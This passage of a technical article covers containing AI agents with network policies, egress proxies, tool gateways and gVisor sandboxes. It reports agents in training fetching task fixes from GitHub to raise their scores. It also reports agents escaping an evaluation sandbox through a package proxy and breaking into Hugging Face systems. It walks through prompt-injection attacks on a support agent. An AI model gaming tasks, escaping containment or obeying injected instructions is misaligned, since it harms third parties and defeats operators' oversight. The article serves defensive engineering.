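kind: FQDNNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: hosted-model
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: agent}
  egress:
  - matches:
    - name: models.example.com
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
```

The agent's ordinary NetworkPolicy still permits connections to the resolver and the gateway, since GKE allows a connection that matches either kind of policy. An administrator who has set the cluster-wide outer limit would have to relax it, because it denies connections to all external addresses except that of the old model endpoint.

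Every DNS answer has a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds for which it remains valid. If the TTL is 300 seconds, the policy works like this:

| Time | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Looks up `models.example.com` | The answer is `203.0.113.10`, and GKE permits that address on port 443 |
| 1 s | Connects to the model | The connection opens |
| 20 s | Connects to another site at the same address | The connection also opens |
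| 310 s | Continues to use the connection from 1 s | The connection keeps working |
| 310 s | Opens a new connection to the old address | GKE refuses it |
| 311 s | Looks up the name again | The answer is `203.0.113.25`, and GKE permits the new address |

A program that caches addresses past their TTL will occasionally fail under this policy, and the failures will look like an unreliable network. Google Cloud says that existing connections stay open even after an operator deletes the policy, so removing the model from the allowlist during an incident doesn't interrupt a transfer already in progress.

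The rule has to contain the name that the program looks up. If `models.example.com` is an alias for a name at a content delivery network, the policy follows the chain of aliases to the final address. But if the program sometimes looks up the content delivery network's name directly, the operator has to list that name too. Wildcard patterns can also match fewer names than expected. On GKE, `*.company.com` matches `api.company.com` but not `eu.api.company.com` or `company.com`.

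Some filters, including Google's firewall for virtual machines, perform their own DNS lookups instead of reading the answers that the workload receives. Large services often return different addresses to different callers, so the firewall might not allow the address that a machine was given. Google Cloud advises against using hostname rules in this firewall for records with a TTL under 90 seconds. For most of Google's own domain names, it recommends using IP addresses instead.

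### Hostname policies on EKS, AKS and GKE

EKS, GKE and AKS (Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service) each add hostname rules in their own way.

| | EKS | AKS | GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy object | `ApplicationNetworkPolicy` | Cilium's network policies | `FQDNNetworkPolicy` |
| Main requirement | Nodes launched by EKS Auto Mode | Azure's Cilium-based networking and a paid add-on | Dataplane V2 |
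| Restricts lookups as well as connections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Documented limit | No effect on other nodes | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests per second | 50 addresses per policy |

Podala Narasimha compares the same three services, but the providers' documentation differs from his account in places. He writes that the network policies of Amazon's network plugin can't use domain names, so EKS operators need Cilium or an egress proxy. That remains true for ordinary EKS nodes, but AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced hostname rules in December 2025 for nodes that EKS Auto Mode launches.

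A cluster can contain both kinds of node, but the hostname rules work only on Auto Mode nodes. An operator who relies on these rules should therefore make sure that Kubernetes schedules the agent only on those nodes. AWS also warns against giving an `ApplicationNetworkPolicy` the same name as a NetworkPolicy in the same namespace. EKS accepts both without an error but may enforce neither correctly.

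Podala Narasimha reports that GKE limits each domain name to 50 addresses, but Google Cloud applies that limit to a whole policy and gives a separate quota of 100 addresses per hostname. Google Cloud doesn't explain how the two limits interact, so the safest approach is to assume a maximum of 50 addresses across all the names in a policy. A single model endpoint is unlikely to approach that maximum, but a policy for several large services might.

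His figure for AKS matches the documentation. Microsoft says that pods with hostname policies may slow down when they handle more than 1,000 requests per second, but doesn't specify whether these are DNS lookups or requests of any kind. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model is unlikely to reach either number, but a gateway that serves hundreds of agents might.

The difference in lookups matters more for containment. On EKS, a proxy checks each lookup against the allowlist before passing it to the cluster's resolver, and EKS permits the address only after the answer comes back. AKS does much the same with a security agent on each node, which keeps resolving names if the main Cilium agent fails. GKE blocks connections to unlisted sites but lets the pod look up any name.

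Until now, the example cluster's resolver has answered queries only for internal names, so the agent couldn't use lookups to send data out. A hosted model requires at least one external lookup, but a resolver that forwarded every query would let the agent send data out through its lookups. On GKE, the operator would need to restrict the resolver separately so that it forwards only queries for `models.example.com`.

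Podala Narasimha's Cilium policy uses a wildcard to permit DNS lookups of every name, but it permits connections to only a few destinations. It wouldn't work as printed on AKS, where Microsoft doesn't support a wildcard that matches every domain. An operator who copies the policy to a Cilium cluster outside AKS should replace the wildcard with the model's domain name.

Private connectivity avoids most of this. All three cloud providers can give their own hosted models a private address inside a company's network, which is how the example cluster started out. An ordinary NetworkPolicy can then permit that one address, which unrelated sites don't share, and the agent doesn't need external lookups. For a single model endpoint, this is probably better than any hostname policy.

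### A second check outside the node

Hostname policies on all three services depend on software that runs on the pod's own node. An attacker who escapes from a pod and takes over the node could switch that software off. Snowflake, a cloud data platform company, built its network for customers' code with this possibility in mind. The system checks each outgoing packet on the node and again at an egress proxy on a different machine (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026, *SNAS*).

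The customers' code runs in gVisor sandboxes. A connection from one of them works as follows:

1. The customer lists the hostnames or addresses that the code may contact. For each job, Snowflake's control service looks up the hostnames and turns the list into permitted pairs of address and port. It signs this policy and sends it to the node and to the egress proxies.
2. The sandbox has its own network interface, linked to another interface on the node. A small program in the node's kernel checks every packet that arrives there. It blocks and logs any packet whose destination the policy doesn't permit.
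3. The node wraps each permitted packet in an outer packet addressed to an egress proxy, and attaches the policy's identifier.
4. The proxy unwraps the packet and checks its destination against the signed policy. It then sends the packet to the internet from the proxy's own public address.

The node's check runs outside the gVisor sandbox, so code in the sandbox can't alter it. A compromised node could skip this check, but the proxy would still check its connections. The node can't add a destination to the policy, because only the control service has the signing key and the proxies reject policies with invalid signatures.

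An attacker who controls a node might also try to use another customer's less restrictive policy. To prevent this, the proxies check that the node is allowed to run jobs for that customer's account. The attacker could presumably still contact every destination that the node's own jobs are allowed to contact.

Sharma and colleagues report that the node's check took less than 10 microseconds at the 90th percentile and less than 50 at the 99th. A single connection through the whole system reached over 90% of the network card's maximum speed. They also measured a proxy running as an ordinary program, which added at least ten times as much delay per request.

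These are Snowflake's measurements, mostly from two years of production, and nobody outside the company appears to have reproduced them. The 50 microseconds exclude the trip to the egress proxy, which accounts for most of the added delay. The figures are good evidence that checking every packet on the node adds little delay, but an operator would have to measure the full delay from a remote proxy in their own network.

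The evidence on security is weaker. The paper says that the node's check has blocked a substantial number of attempts to break policy, but it gives no count. It also says that Snowflake has never observed a violation get past both checks, but cautions that this is not a formal guarantee. Snowflake could also have failed to notice a violation.

If a proxy fails, its connections break and clients have to reconnect through another one, so traffic doesn't bypass the check. The system also limits each job's bandwidth, and in Snowflake's tests it kept bandwidth within 2% of the chosen rate. Snowflake added the limit to share capacity fairly among customers, but it would also slow the theft of a large database.

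SNAS still filters only by address and port. Customers much prefer to write hostnames, but the control service converts these to addresses. A permitted site that shares its address with others should therefore cause the same problem as on GKE. A policy also can't change while a job is running, so a long job may lose contact with a service that moves to a new address.

### Filters for agents in training

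Two other designs from 2026 can inspect more of a connection. Both belong to companies that train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Agents in training therefore have a reason to look for answers online even without an attacker.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of programming tasks in which agents could find the correct fix in the project's version history. After the team at General Reasoning removed that history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

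Many tasks need to download packages, so General Reasoning couldn't always cut off the network. Instead, it gave each sandbox its own policy at an egress proxy. The agents run with administrator rights inside a gVisor sandbox, so the team trusts nothing inside the sandbox and enforces the rules at the proxy and in a Kubernetes network policy.

The proxy decrypts each request and compares it with an ordered list of rules on host, path and HTTP method. It refuses any request that no rule permits. It answers refused requests with an error that includes the reason, so the agent's tools fail immediately instead of waiting for a reply. Operators can run a new policy in audit mode, which logs what the policy would refuse without blocking anything.

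Package registries needed their own rules. The public registry for the Go programming language serves any later version of a project, including versions that contain the fix an agent is supposed to write. Copies of the project under other names can also contain the fix. General Reasoning therefore places rules that deny the task's project and its copies before the rule that permits the registry. A hostname policy couldn't block only these packages, because the permitted ones come from the same host.

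The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a different kind of filter that the company Reflection uses. Each sandbox has a separate component that processes its packets using gVisor's network code as a library. The sandbox's connection ends at this component, which opens a new one on the sandbox's behalf if the policy allows it. The filter works with any sandbox, including a small virtual machine, because it uses only gVisor's network code.

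Reflection's filter allows or blocks connections based on destination, protocol and DNS lookup, and reads the TLS name when necessary. Permitted connections then pass through a shared egress service, which receives the sandbox's identity with each connection and can log requests by sandbox. When hundreds of sandboxes share one public address, such a log may be the only way to find out which agent contacted a particular site.

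The filter can also send package requests to an internal mirror or a chosen snapshot of a registry. This may be a more reliable solution to the problem General Reasoning found, because a snapshot taken before the fix can't contain it. The operator also doesn't have to think of every name the public registry might use for the same code. But someone has to maintain the snapshots, and an agent that needs a newer package won't find it.

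Both companies decrypt at least some traffic. Reflection Team installed its own certificate authority in the sandboxes and configured common package managers to trust it. Programs with their own list of trusted authorities need extra work, and programs that accept only one particular certificate can't work when their traffic is decrypted.

A sandbox may need broad access while it prepares a task and much less once the agent starts work. In General Reasoning's Avalon-M1 design, the proxy handles the switch to the stricter policy by closing every connection opened under the old one and checking all new requests against the new one. The system then reports that the switch is complete, and the agent's first command can't run until it does. NetworkPolicy gives operators no such confirmation, and old connections may survive the change.

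That last feature seems the most valuable one to copy for containment in production, because it would let an operator cut off a hijacked agent and know that the cut had taken effect. Neither company gives figures for the delay its filter adds or for how often agents got around it, so the comparison is based on how the designs work, not on how well they have performed.

### An allowed destination lends its own reach

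An allowlist controls only which services an agent can contact directly. If the agent can take over a permitted service, or get it to fetch something, the agent can also reach whatever that service can reach.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 in which agents had no internet access, but their allowlist included a proxy for downloading software packages. Within roughly the first half hour, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the proxy and used its connection to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GitLab bases its account on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed.

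These agents were stuck on a task and looked for another way to complete it. No outsider had hijacked them. The allowlist worked as written, since the agents connected only to a service it permitted.

GitLab recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can contact as if it were exposed to the internet. For a package proxy, that means limiting its outgoing connections to the registries it serves and denying download-only clients access to its administrative functions. Traffic through such a proxy normally varies little, so long connections, large uploads and requests for missing packages are useful warning signs.

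Suppose the example cluster's code runner gets a package proxy. The policies should let the code runner connect only to the proxy, and let the proxy connect only to the Python registry. Scripts that take over the proxy could then contact the registry freely, but not the customer database or an attacker's server. They could still publish stolen data to the registry if it accepts uploads, which is a good reason to permit only downloads.

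The company could avoid the proxy by building the necessary packages into the code runner's image. The code runner would then keep its original policy of no outgoing connections. Podala Narasimha also gives sandboxes no external access by default. If a task needs external access, he would send the traffic through a proxy that inspects requests and have a person approve the access.

Restricting DNS lookups alone wouldn't contain an agent either, because an agent that already had an outside server's IP address could connect without a lookup. Operators should therefore restrict both lookups and connections, as the hostname policies on EKS and AKS do.

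Data can also leave through the model endpoint, which the agent can't work without. Podala Narasimha would limit what reaches the provider by keeping passwords and unnecessary personal data out of the agent's context, and rely on the contract with the provider for the rest.

Connections to a hosted model are also a risk because the provider serves other customers at the same address. An attacker who controls the agent's code could send data to their own account with that provider, and neither a hostname rule nor the name in the TLS handshake would distinguish those requests from legitimate ones. One remedy is to keep the company's API key outside the agent's pod, in a proxy that removes any key the agent sends and inserts the company's own. Every request then goes to the company's account. If the hosted model can browse the web or fetch files, the operator must also disable those functions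 or treat every site they can contact as reachable by the agent.

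## What the gateway checks once all calls pass through it

The network rules can't distinguish a request for one customer's record from a request for a thousand, because both are connections to port 8080 on the gateway. The gateway therefore has to inspect each call to determine whether to forward it.

### The path of one call

Suppose a customer files ticket 4711 to ask why their bill has doubled. The agent needs the customer's record, so it sends this call:

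```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_customer", "arguments": {"id": "C-208"}}}
```

A gateway can handle it in six steps:

1. The gateway identifies the pod's service account, for example from the pod's certificate or a token in the request. If an employee gave the agent the job, the gateway also checks the employee's token.
2. It looks up whether this agent may call `get_customer`.
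3. It checks the arguments, in this case whether C-208 is the customer who filed the ticket.
4. It attaches a credential that the database server accepts and the agent never sees.
5. It forwards the call. The database server queries the customer database with its own password.
6. It logs the call and the decision, and returns the result to the agent.

The first step establishes which pod is calling, but not who controls it. A hijacked agent keeps its certificate, so the later steps have to limit the damage.

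The employee's token matters because a junior employee could otherwise use the agent to open records they aren't allowed to open themselves. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway exchanges this token for a narrower one that identifies both the employee and the agent, and the tool server then allows only what both are allowed to do. The support agent takes its tickets from a queue, so there is usually no employee whose permissions could limit a call. Its own permissions therefore have to be narrow.

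A gateway that checks the tool's name only in the `Mcp-Name` header can approve the wrong call. An attacker who runs code in the agent's pod can write `get_ticket` in the header and `get_customer` in the body, and the call would go through unless the tool server rejects the mismatch.

The gateway can also guard against tools that change after an operator approves them. In Podala Narasimha's design, it stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's description at approval and blocks the server if the description changes. The gateway also limits the size of results and how often an agent may call a tool. These limits are crude, but they would slow a hijacked agent that tries to copy the whole customer database.

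All these checks have to run outside the agent's process. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows three ways for code in that process to defeat a safety library loaded alongside it: never call the library, overwrite its functions, or change its verdict before the program reads it. None of these requires a bug in the library. Son puts the gateway in the kernel of a custom operating system. On Kubernetes, running the gateway in its own pod gives much the same separation, provided the network rules block every route that bypasses it.

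Son's gateway also uses a language model to judge whether each call looks dangerous. This took 358 milliseconds per call, while all the other checks and the log entry together took 11.3 microseconds. Without the model, the gateway's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.789 to 0.357 on 101 test prompts. That suggests fixed rules miss many attacks, although the test was small and run by a single author on their own system. An attacker can also try to fool the model, so it seems better as an addition to fixed rules than as a replacement.

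### Why a list of tool names is not enough

Podala Narasimha's operations agent can change how many copies of a service are running. Here are two calls it might make to the same tool:

```
{"name": "k8s_scale", "arguments":
  {"namespace": "prod-payments", "deployment": "checkout", "replicas": 6}}

{"name": "k8s_scale", "arguments":
  {"namespace": "prod-payments", "deployment": "checkout", "replicas": 0}}
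```

The first call runs six copies of the checkout service, while the second takes the service offline, so customers can no longer pay. A list of permitted tool names has to allow both calls or refuse both.

His gateway therefore sends the agent's identity, the user, the tool and the arguments to a policy engine, a separate program that evaluates rules. The example policy comes to this:

| Call | Decision |
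|---|---|
| Read logs, metrics or objects in the agent's own namespaces | Allow |
| Open a pull request in an approved repository | Allow, since a person reviews it before merging |
| Scale or restart a service in one of its production namespaces | Hold until a person approves |
| Scale a service to zero | Refuse |
| Anything else | Refuse |

An approval applies to one exact combination of tool and arguments, and it expires. The agent can't get approval for six replicas and then use it to ask for zero.

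The rule forbids only scaling to zero, but scaling a busy service from twenty copies to one would probably take it down as well. The rule also compares `replicas` with the number 0, so it wouldn't match the text `"0"`, which a lenient tool server might convert to a number. In production the policy would still hold that call for approval, but a tired reviewer might let it through. Checking the arguments against the tool's schema first would catch the wrong type. The rule would also be safer if it set a permitted range, such as three to twelve copies, instead of listing forbidden values.

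Some rules need facts that aren't in the call. To check that customer C-208 filed ticket 4711, the gateway has to get the customer's ID from the ticket system, because a hijacked agent would supply whatever ID made the call pass. Someone has to work out which facts to look up, and where, for every sensitive tool. I expect this to take most of the effort of running a gateway.

### The proposed Kubernetes API for tool permissions

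Each gateway product has its own format for these rules. The prototype standard from Kube Agentic Networking has two main objects. An `XBackend` describes a tool server, and an `XAccessPolicy` lists who may use it and how. This policy would let the support agent call one tool on the database server:

```yaml
apiVersion: agentic.networking.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: XAccessPolicy
metadata:
  name: support-agent-database
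  namespace: tools
spec:
  targetRefs:
  - group: agentic.networking.x-k8s.io
    kind: XBackend
    name: database-server
  action: Allow
  rules:
  - name: read-one-customer
    source:
      type: ServiceAccount
      serviceAccount: {name: support-agent, namespace: agents}
    authorization:
      type: Inline
      mcp:
        methods:
        - name: tools/call
          params: [get_customer]
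```

Under the default in Kube Agentic Networking's *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking*, an agent may open a session and list the tools, but the gateway refuses every `tools/call` that no policy allows. The agent therefore can't call a new tool until someone grants access. The prototype doesn't filter the list, so the agent can still see tools it may not call and read their descriptions.

The prototype compares the entries in the `params` field only with the tool's name, although the field looks like a place for argument rules. The policy above would therefore let the agent read any customer's record.

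For rules about a call's arguments, an operator can set `action: ExternalAuth`, which hands the decision to a separate service. Kube Agentic Networking's *External Authorization Quickstart* uses this to limit an agent to questions about two approved GitHub repositories. The gateway forwards the call's arguments, and the service checks `repoName` against its list. If a tool server has both kinds of policy, a call has to satisfy both. If the gateway can't reach the service, it refuses the call by default.

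This prototype's gateway returns refusals as errors inside a response with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a monitoring system that counts HTTP errors would miss them. This matters because a sudden run of refused calls is one of the better signs that someone has hijacked an agent.

Operators can also write conditions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), but these may work differently on another gateway. According to Kube Agentic Networking's *Dynamic Auth*, `request.path` includes the query string in Envoy, a widely used proxy, but not in agentgateway. The proposal also advises against conditions that admit everyone except a blocked role, because they grant access by default.

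The prototype identifies agents but not the people using them, because it does not yet support user tokens. Existing gateways already support them. For example, agentgateway's *Release notes* describe token checks for MCP that operators configure on each route.

Kube Agentic Networking warns against using its API in production, and its *API design* describes the API as early alpha that could still change significantly. For now, an operator who needs tool permissions has to write them in a particular gateway's format, where the default refusal is worth copying.

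### Where the credentials belong

An agent that never holds a password can't leak it. This matters most for services outside the cluster, because a stolen GitHub key works from anywhere on the internet, where the cluster's network rules can't block it.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes the company's own product, a proxy that adds credentials to requests from sandboxed agents. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, on the same machine. When the agent's code contacts a private code repository, the proxy intercepts the request, adds the secret key in a header and sends it on. It can use a different key for each sandbox, log requests, and refuse any method other than `GET`.

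Cloudflare compares this with two other arrangements. An ordinary API token in the sandbox is simple, but the agent can leak it, so the operator has to keep replacing it. An identity token that the agent exchanges for short-lived access is safer, but many services don't support the exchange. Cloudflare has an interest in this comparison and gives no measurements, but storing a token in the sandbox is a weakness regardless of whose proxy replaces it.

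The proxy protects the key but doesn't prevent its misuse. While an attacker controls the agent, they can send any request that the proxy will add a key to. A service that repeats request headers in its replies would even reveal the key to the agent. Allowing only `GET` requests doesn't stop data from leaving either, because an attacker can put it in the URL.

For tools the company runs itself, the tool server is a better place to keep credentials than the gateway. Podala Narasimha's tool servers fetch them from a secret manager and never include them in results. In the example cluster, someone who broke into the tickets server would find only the password for the tickets store. The gateway needs to hold service credentials only for tool servers that somebody else runs.

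### Permitted calls that combine into harm

An attacker files a ticket that tells the agent to look up the lowest price the company will accept and include it in the answer. The agent searches the internal documents and replies to the ticket, both of which it is allowed to do. The price leaves the company in an ordinary reply, and the agent never connects to the internet.

No rule about a single call reliably prevents this. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that the gateway also compare each call with what the agent has already done. The design, called the Agentic Principal Chain, assigns every tool an action type, such as reading or sending outside the company. An operator lists pairs of types that may not occur in the same session. The gateway records the types already used and applies one test:

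```
Refuse a call of type t if
  the session already contains a call of some type u,
  and the pair {t, u} is on the prohibited list.
```

If reading and sending outside form a prohibited pair, the gateway allows the document search but refuses the reply that follows. The pair is prohibited in either order, so an agent that has already replied to a customer can't search the documents.

An attacker might avoid the pair by first copying the document elsewhere and sending it from there. Muruaga therefore adds ordered sequences of three or more types. The gateway also compares each call with a task the operator declared at the start, and refuses any call it can't log.

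Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of calls can produce a prohibited outcome if, for each prohibited outcome, the list includes at least one pair of calls that the outcome requires. The gateway also has to check calls one at a time, or two agents working together could each make one of the paired calls at the same moment. The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the condition about the list.

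That condition is awkward for the support agent, whose job is to read documents and reply to customers. Prohibiting the pair would stop it from working. Muruaga lets a declared task exempt a pair, but exempting this one would remove the protection where the attack happens. The operator would do better to treat reading public help pages and reading internal documents as different action types, and prohibit only the combination of reading internal documents and replying. This works only if someone has sorted the documents correctly.

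#### Inserting the attack directly

Tests of prompt injection usually measure the model and its defenses together, so a low success rate may only mean that the model ignored the attack. Muruaga removed the model's judgment from the test. The evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while an attacker tries to redirect them. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call itself. It did this for 609 pairs of task and attack, with and without the gateway's checks:

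| Attacker's aim | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration (sending out data or money) | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% in all four domains |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without the checks because they depended on something the agent hadn't done yet.

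Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the checks. In 14 of them the attacker's call had the same action type as the real task, so an agent that was supposed to create one calendar event could also create the attacker's. The other four deleted files because the list didn't prohibit reading followed by deleting.

On a separate benchmark, InjecAgent, the checks blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list. Of the attacks that did direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list, because they needed only one call of a permitted type. Scaling a service to zero is an attack of this kind, so the gateway also needs rules for call arguments.

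The checks also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 pairs of task and attack, the agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving the calls that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those calls. With simulated approval, the rate was unchanged for travel tasks but fell by 13 points for Slack tasks. In real use, people would also have to spend time approving calls.

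The zero for exfiltration is encouraging, but Muruaga wrote the rules separately for each domain of the benchmark, and a company's first attempt at a list would probably have gaps. The inserted attack always came at the same point and didn't adapt after a refusal. Progent, a rival system with hand-written rules for each tool, also let no attacks through in Muruaga's comparison and completed about as many tasks. So the results show that a gateway can work by remembering earlier calls, but they don't establish that it needs to.

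A gateway that keeps a record of calls also needs its own way to group them into sessions, because MCP requests no longer depend on a session. It can't let the agent decide when a new session begins. Even then, an agent that reads a document in one session and sends it in the next gets past the check, as Muruaga acknowledges. Starting a new pod for each ticket would help, because the agent couldn't carry the text over in its own memory, but it could still save the text in a store and retrieve it later.

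### If an attacker takes over the gateway

The main objection to this design is that it concentrates so much in the gateway, which can reach every tool server, receives every result, and may hold credentials. The gateway also has to parse text that attackers have written, and a flaw in the parser could give them control of it. Muruaga's guarantees assume that this doesn't happen.

Without a gateway, however, the agent would need direct routes to the tool servers and the credentials to use them. The agent also routinely reads text that attackers can write, and it is designed to act on what it reads. The gateway runs fixed code that its operator can review and test, so it is still the better place for that access. Several measures can limit what an attacker would gain by compromising the gateway.

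A company with many agents can run separate gateways, preferably one for each group of agents, with routes only to the tools that group uses. Splitting them by tool, with one gateway for documents and another for tickets, would defeat the check on combinations because neither gateway would receive both calls.

The gateway's own network policy also helps, because an attacker who controls the gateway still has no direct route to the internet. A separate authorization service or log store would need its own exception, which the operator should keep as narrow as the agent's.

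Tool servers can make their own checks instead of trusting what the gateway forwards. The database server could use a read-only account limited to the columns needed for support work. If it also verifies the identity provider's signature on the employee's token, a compromised gateway can't forge a token, although it can misuse any that pass through it.

The Kubernetes API server can make the final check on changes to the cluster. An admission policy is a rule that the server applies to each change before accepting it. Podala Narasimha gives one that blocks agents from scaling a service to zero. This policy would work even if the gateway approved the call by mistake.

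As printed, though, the policy applies only to service accounts in the `agents` namespace. In his design, the tool server makes the change using its own account from another namespace, so the policy would not apply to the request. His architecture does call for admission policies that also cover the tool servers' identities, but an operator who copies the example has to add those accounts before relying on it.

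## What a gVisor sandbox isolates

gVisor puts a second kernel between the node and the scripts run by the example cluster's code runner, which makes it much harder for a script to attack the node's own kernel. The gateway's checks and the network rules don't protect the node's kernel from these scripts.

### What an ordinary container shares with its node

An ordinary container is a set of processes that the Linux kernel restricts. Namespaces give the processes their own view of the file system, the network and the other running processes. Control groups, or cgroups, cap their processor time and memory. Capabilities divide an administrator's powers into separate permissions, most of which a container doesn't need. A seccomp filter can block particular system calls.

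The host kernel enforces all of these limits, so a flaw in one permitted system call may let an attacker bypass them all. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise".

A tighter seccomp filter leaves fewer system calls to attack, but someone has to tailor it to the program. That is difficult for a code runner, because nobody knows in advance which calls the agent's scripts will need. A filter broad enough for any script leaves most of the kernel exposed. Some calls, such as `ioctl`, cover so many operations that permitting them at all is risky.

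A virtual machine avoids the problem by giving the script its own complete kernel, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start. gVisor also provides a separate kernel, called the Sentry, but runs it as an ordinary process on the node. Its developers wrote the Sentry from scratch in Go, which prevents most memory errors. All containers in a pod share one Sentry, but each has its own helper process, the Gofer, that provides its files.

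According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes a script's system call straight through to the host. The Sentry may make its own host calls, but the script can't choose those calls or set their arguments directly. The script also can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry doesn't implement.

### A call that the Sentry answers alone

Suppose a script asks for its own process ID with the system call `getpid`. gVisor first has to intercept the call, which is the job of a component it calls a platform. gVisor's *Platform Guide* names Systrap as the default since mid-2023. With Systrap, the call proceeds like this:

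1. The script makes the system call. A seccomp rule tells the host kernel to stop the call instead of carrying it out.
2. The host kernel sends a signal, `SIGSYS`, to the thread that made the call.
3. A signal handler that gVisor installed beforehand passes control to the Sentry. According to gVisor's *package systrap*, the handler runs on a stack in memory that it shares with the Sentry.
4. The Sentry finds the process in its own table and supplies the ID.
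5. The script continues with the answer.

When a script in the sandbox calls `getpid`, the host kernel doesn't handle the call. The script gets the ID of a process in the Sentry's table, and that process doesn't appear in the node's process list. Systrap uses seccomp to divert all of the script's calls to the Sentry, whereas an ordinary seccomp filter lets approved calls through to the host kernel.

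The host kernel still has to catch the call and deliver the signal, so a script can always trigger that code. gVisor's other supported platform, KVM, relies on different host code. It uses the processor's virtualization features, and the Sentry acts as the guest operating system. The script runs inside that guest with the privileges of an ordinary program.

KVM is usually faster on a physical machine, and Systrap is usually faster when the node is itself a virtual machine. Programs should behave the same on either, but a flaw in one interception mechanism does not necessarily affect the other. gVisor's documentation cautions against assuming that virtualization hardware alone makes a system safer. An older platform, ptrace, remains in the code, but the project no longer supports it.

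Some calls need a little help from the host. For example, if a script reads from a pipe that another process hasn't written to yet, a thread has to wait. The Sentry may then use the host's `futex` call, which Linux provides for such waits.

The Sentry's seccomp filter allows only a limited set of host system calls, including those for synchronization, timers and signals. In the usual configuration, it blocks `connect` and the calls that start a new program. A script can still open connections and start programs, because the Sentry implements these calls inside the sandbox. But if an attacker took over the Sentry and tried to start a program on the node, the host kernel would block the attempt.

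### Opening a file

The Sentry can't handle a request for a file on the node's disk by itself. Originally, it relied on the Gofer to carry out every operation on such a file. gVisor (2023) traces this arrangement to Google's internal systems, where the Gofer fetched files from remote storage and kept the credentials away from the Sentry. The open-source version kept the Gofer even though its files were usually local, and every operation required a round trip between the two processes.

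Since 2023, gVisor has used a faster method called directfs by default. Suppose a script opens `/work/tickets.csv`:

1. Before the script starts, the Gofer assembles the container's files in a separate mount namespace and cuts itself off from the rest of the node's file system.
2. The Sentry starts in an empty mount namespace, so it has no path to any file on the node.
3. The Gofer gives the Sentry file descriptors, which are handles to open files or directories, for the places where the container's file systems begin.
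4. When the script asks for the file, the Sentry calls `openat` on the host, starting from one of those handles.
5. The Sentry uses the resulting descriptor to read the file for the script.

The Sentry's filter permits `openat` only with an option that prevents it from following a symbolic link. gVisor also keeps handles to the host's directories out of the sandbox. An attacker who controlled the Sentry could therefore open the container's files, but shouldn't be able to use a link or `..` to reach the host's files.

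Directfs needs a looser system-call filter than the original arrangement and gives the Sentry more capabilities, including one that bypasses ordinary file permissions. The 2023 post acknowledges that directfs relies less on system-call filters and more on Linux's isolation of file systems, but concludes that this doesn't compromise security. gVisor's *Filesystem* says that turning directfs off increases security and reduces performance.

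With directfs off, the Sentry can't perform file operations on the host and has to send them to the Gofer instead. The Gofer has its own seccomp filter and can access only the container's files. A 2024 version of gVisor's *gofer.go* lists six capabilities as the minimum the Gofer needs to work on those files. For a code runner that executes short, untrusted scripts, the stricter setup seems worth the delay of going through the Gofer, unless the scripts use many files.

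Some of gVisor's documentation still describes the stricter arrangement as if it always applied. For example, a footnote in *Resource Model* says the Sentry can't open host files unless host networking is on. An operator who relies on that description would overestimate the default protection.

### Sending a packet

Now suppose a script in the code runner tries to connect to the customer database, which the cluster's policies forbid. The attempt gets surprisingly far:

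1. When the pod started, the network plugin gave it a virtual network interface linked to the node. gVisor copied the interface's address and routes into its own network stack, Netstack, which runs inside the Sentry.
2. gVisor also gave the Sentry a single raw socket, through which it can send and receive complete packets on that interface.
3. The script calls `connect`. Netstack handles the call and builds the first packet of a TCP connection.
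4. The Sentry writes the packet to the raw socket.
5. The packet crosses to the node's side of the link. The network plugin finds no policy that permits it and drops it.

gVisor's *Networking Guide* explains that all of the sandbox's traffic uses that one socket, except loopback traffic, which never leaves the Sentry. The Sentry can't open another socket on the host. Gudger (2020), in *gVisor Networking Security*, counted at most three host calls for reading and writing packets.

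By comparison, Linux's networking code had about 1.1 million lines at the time, and its most common socket types had over 150 options. An ordinary container can reach much of that code through its system calls. With a gVisor pod, the host moves finished packets, which it already has to do for traffic from the internet. Gudger hopes that long exposure to such traffic has made the code that moves packets more robust, but he offers no measurements.

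An operator can set gVisor to use the host's network stack instead, usually for speed. That setting lets the Sentry make 15 additional host calls, some of which create new file descriptors. According to a reply in the project's discussion group thread *Gvisor and network=host*, the Sentry still handles files and everything else unrelated to networking.

The `--network=host` setting changes which kernel handles the pod's connections. It doesn't change the pod's network address, unlike Kubernetes' `hostNetwork: true`, which is easy to confuse with it.

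### Which network rules still apply

The network plugin can treat packets the same way whether Linux or Netstack built them. As long as it checks traffic on the node's side of the link, the policies in the example cluster work on a gVisor pod as they do on any other. The Snowflake system that Sharma and colleagues describe depends on this.

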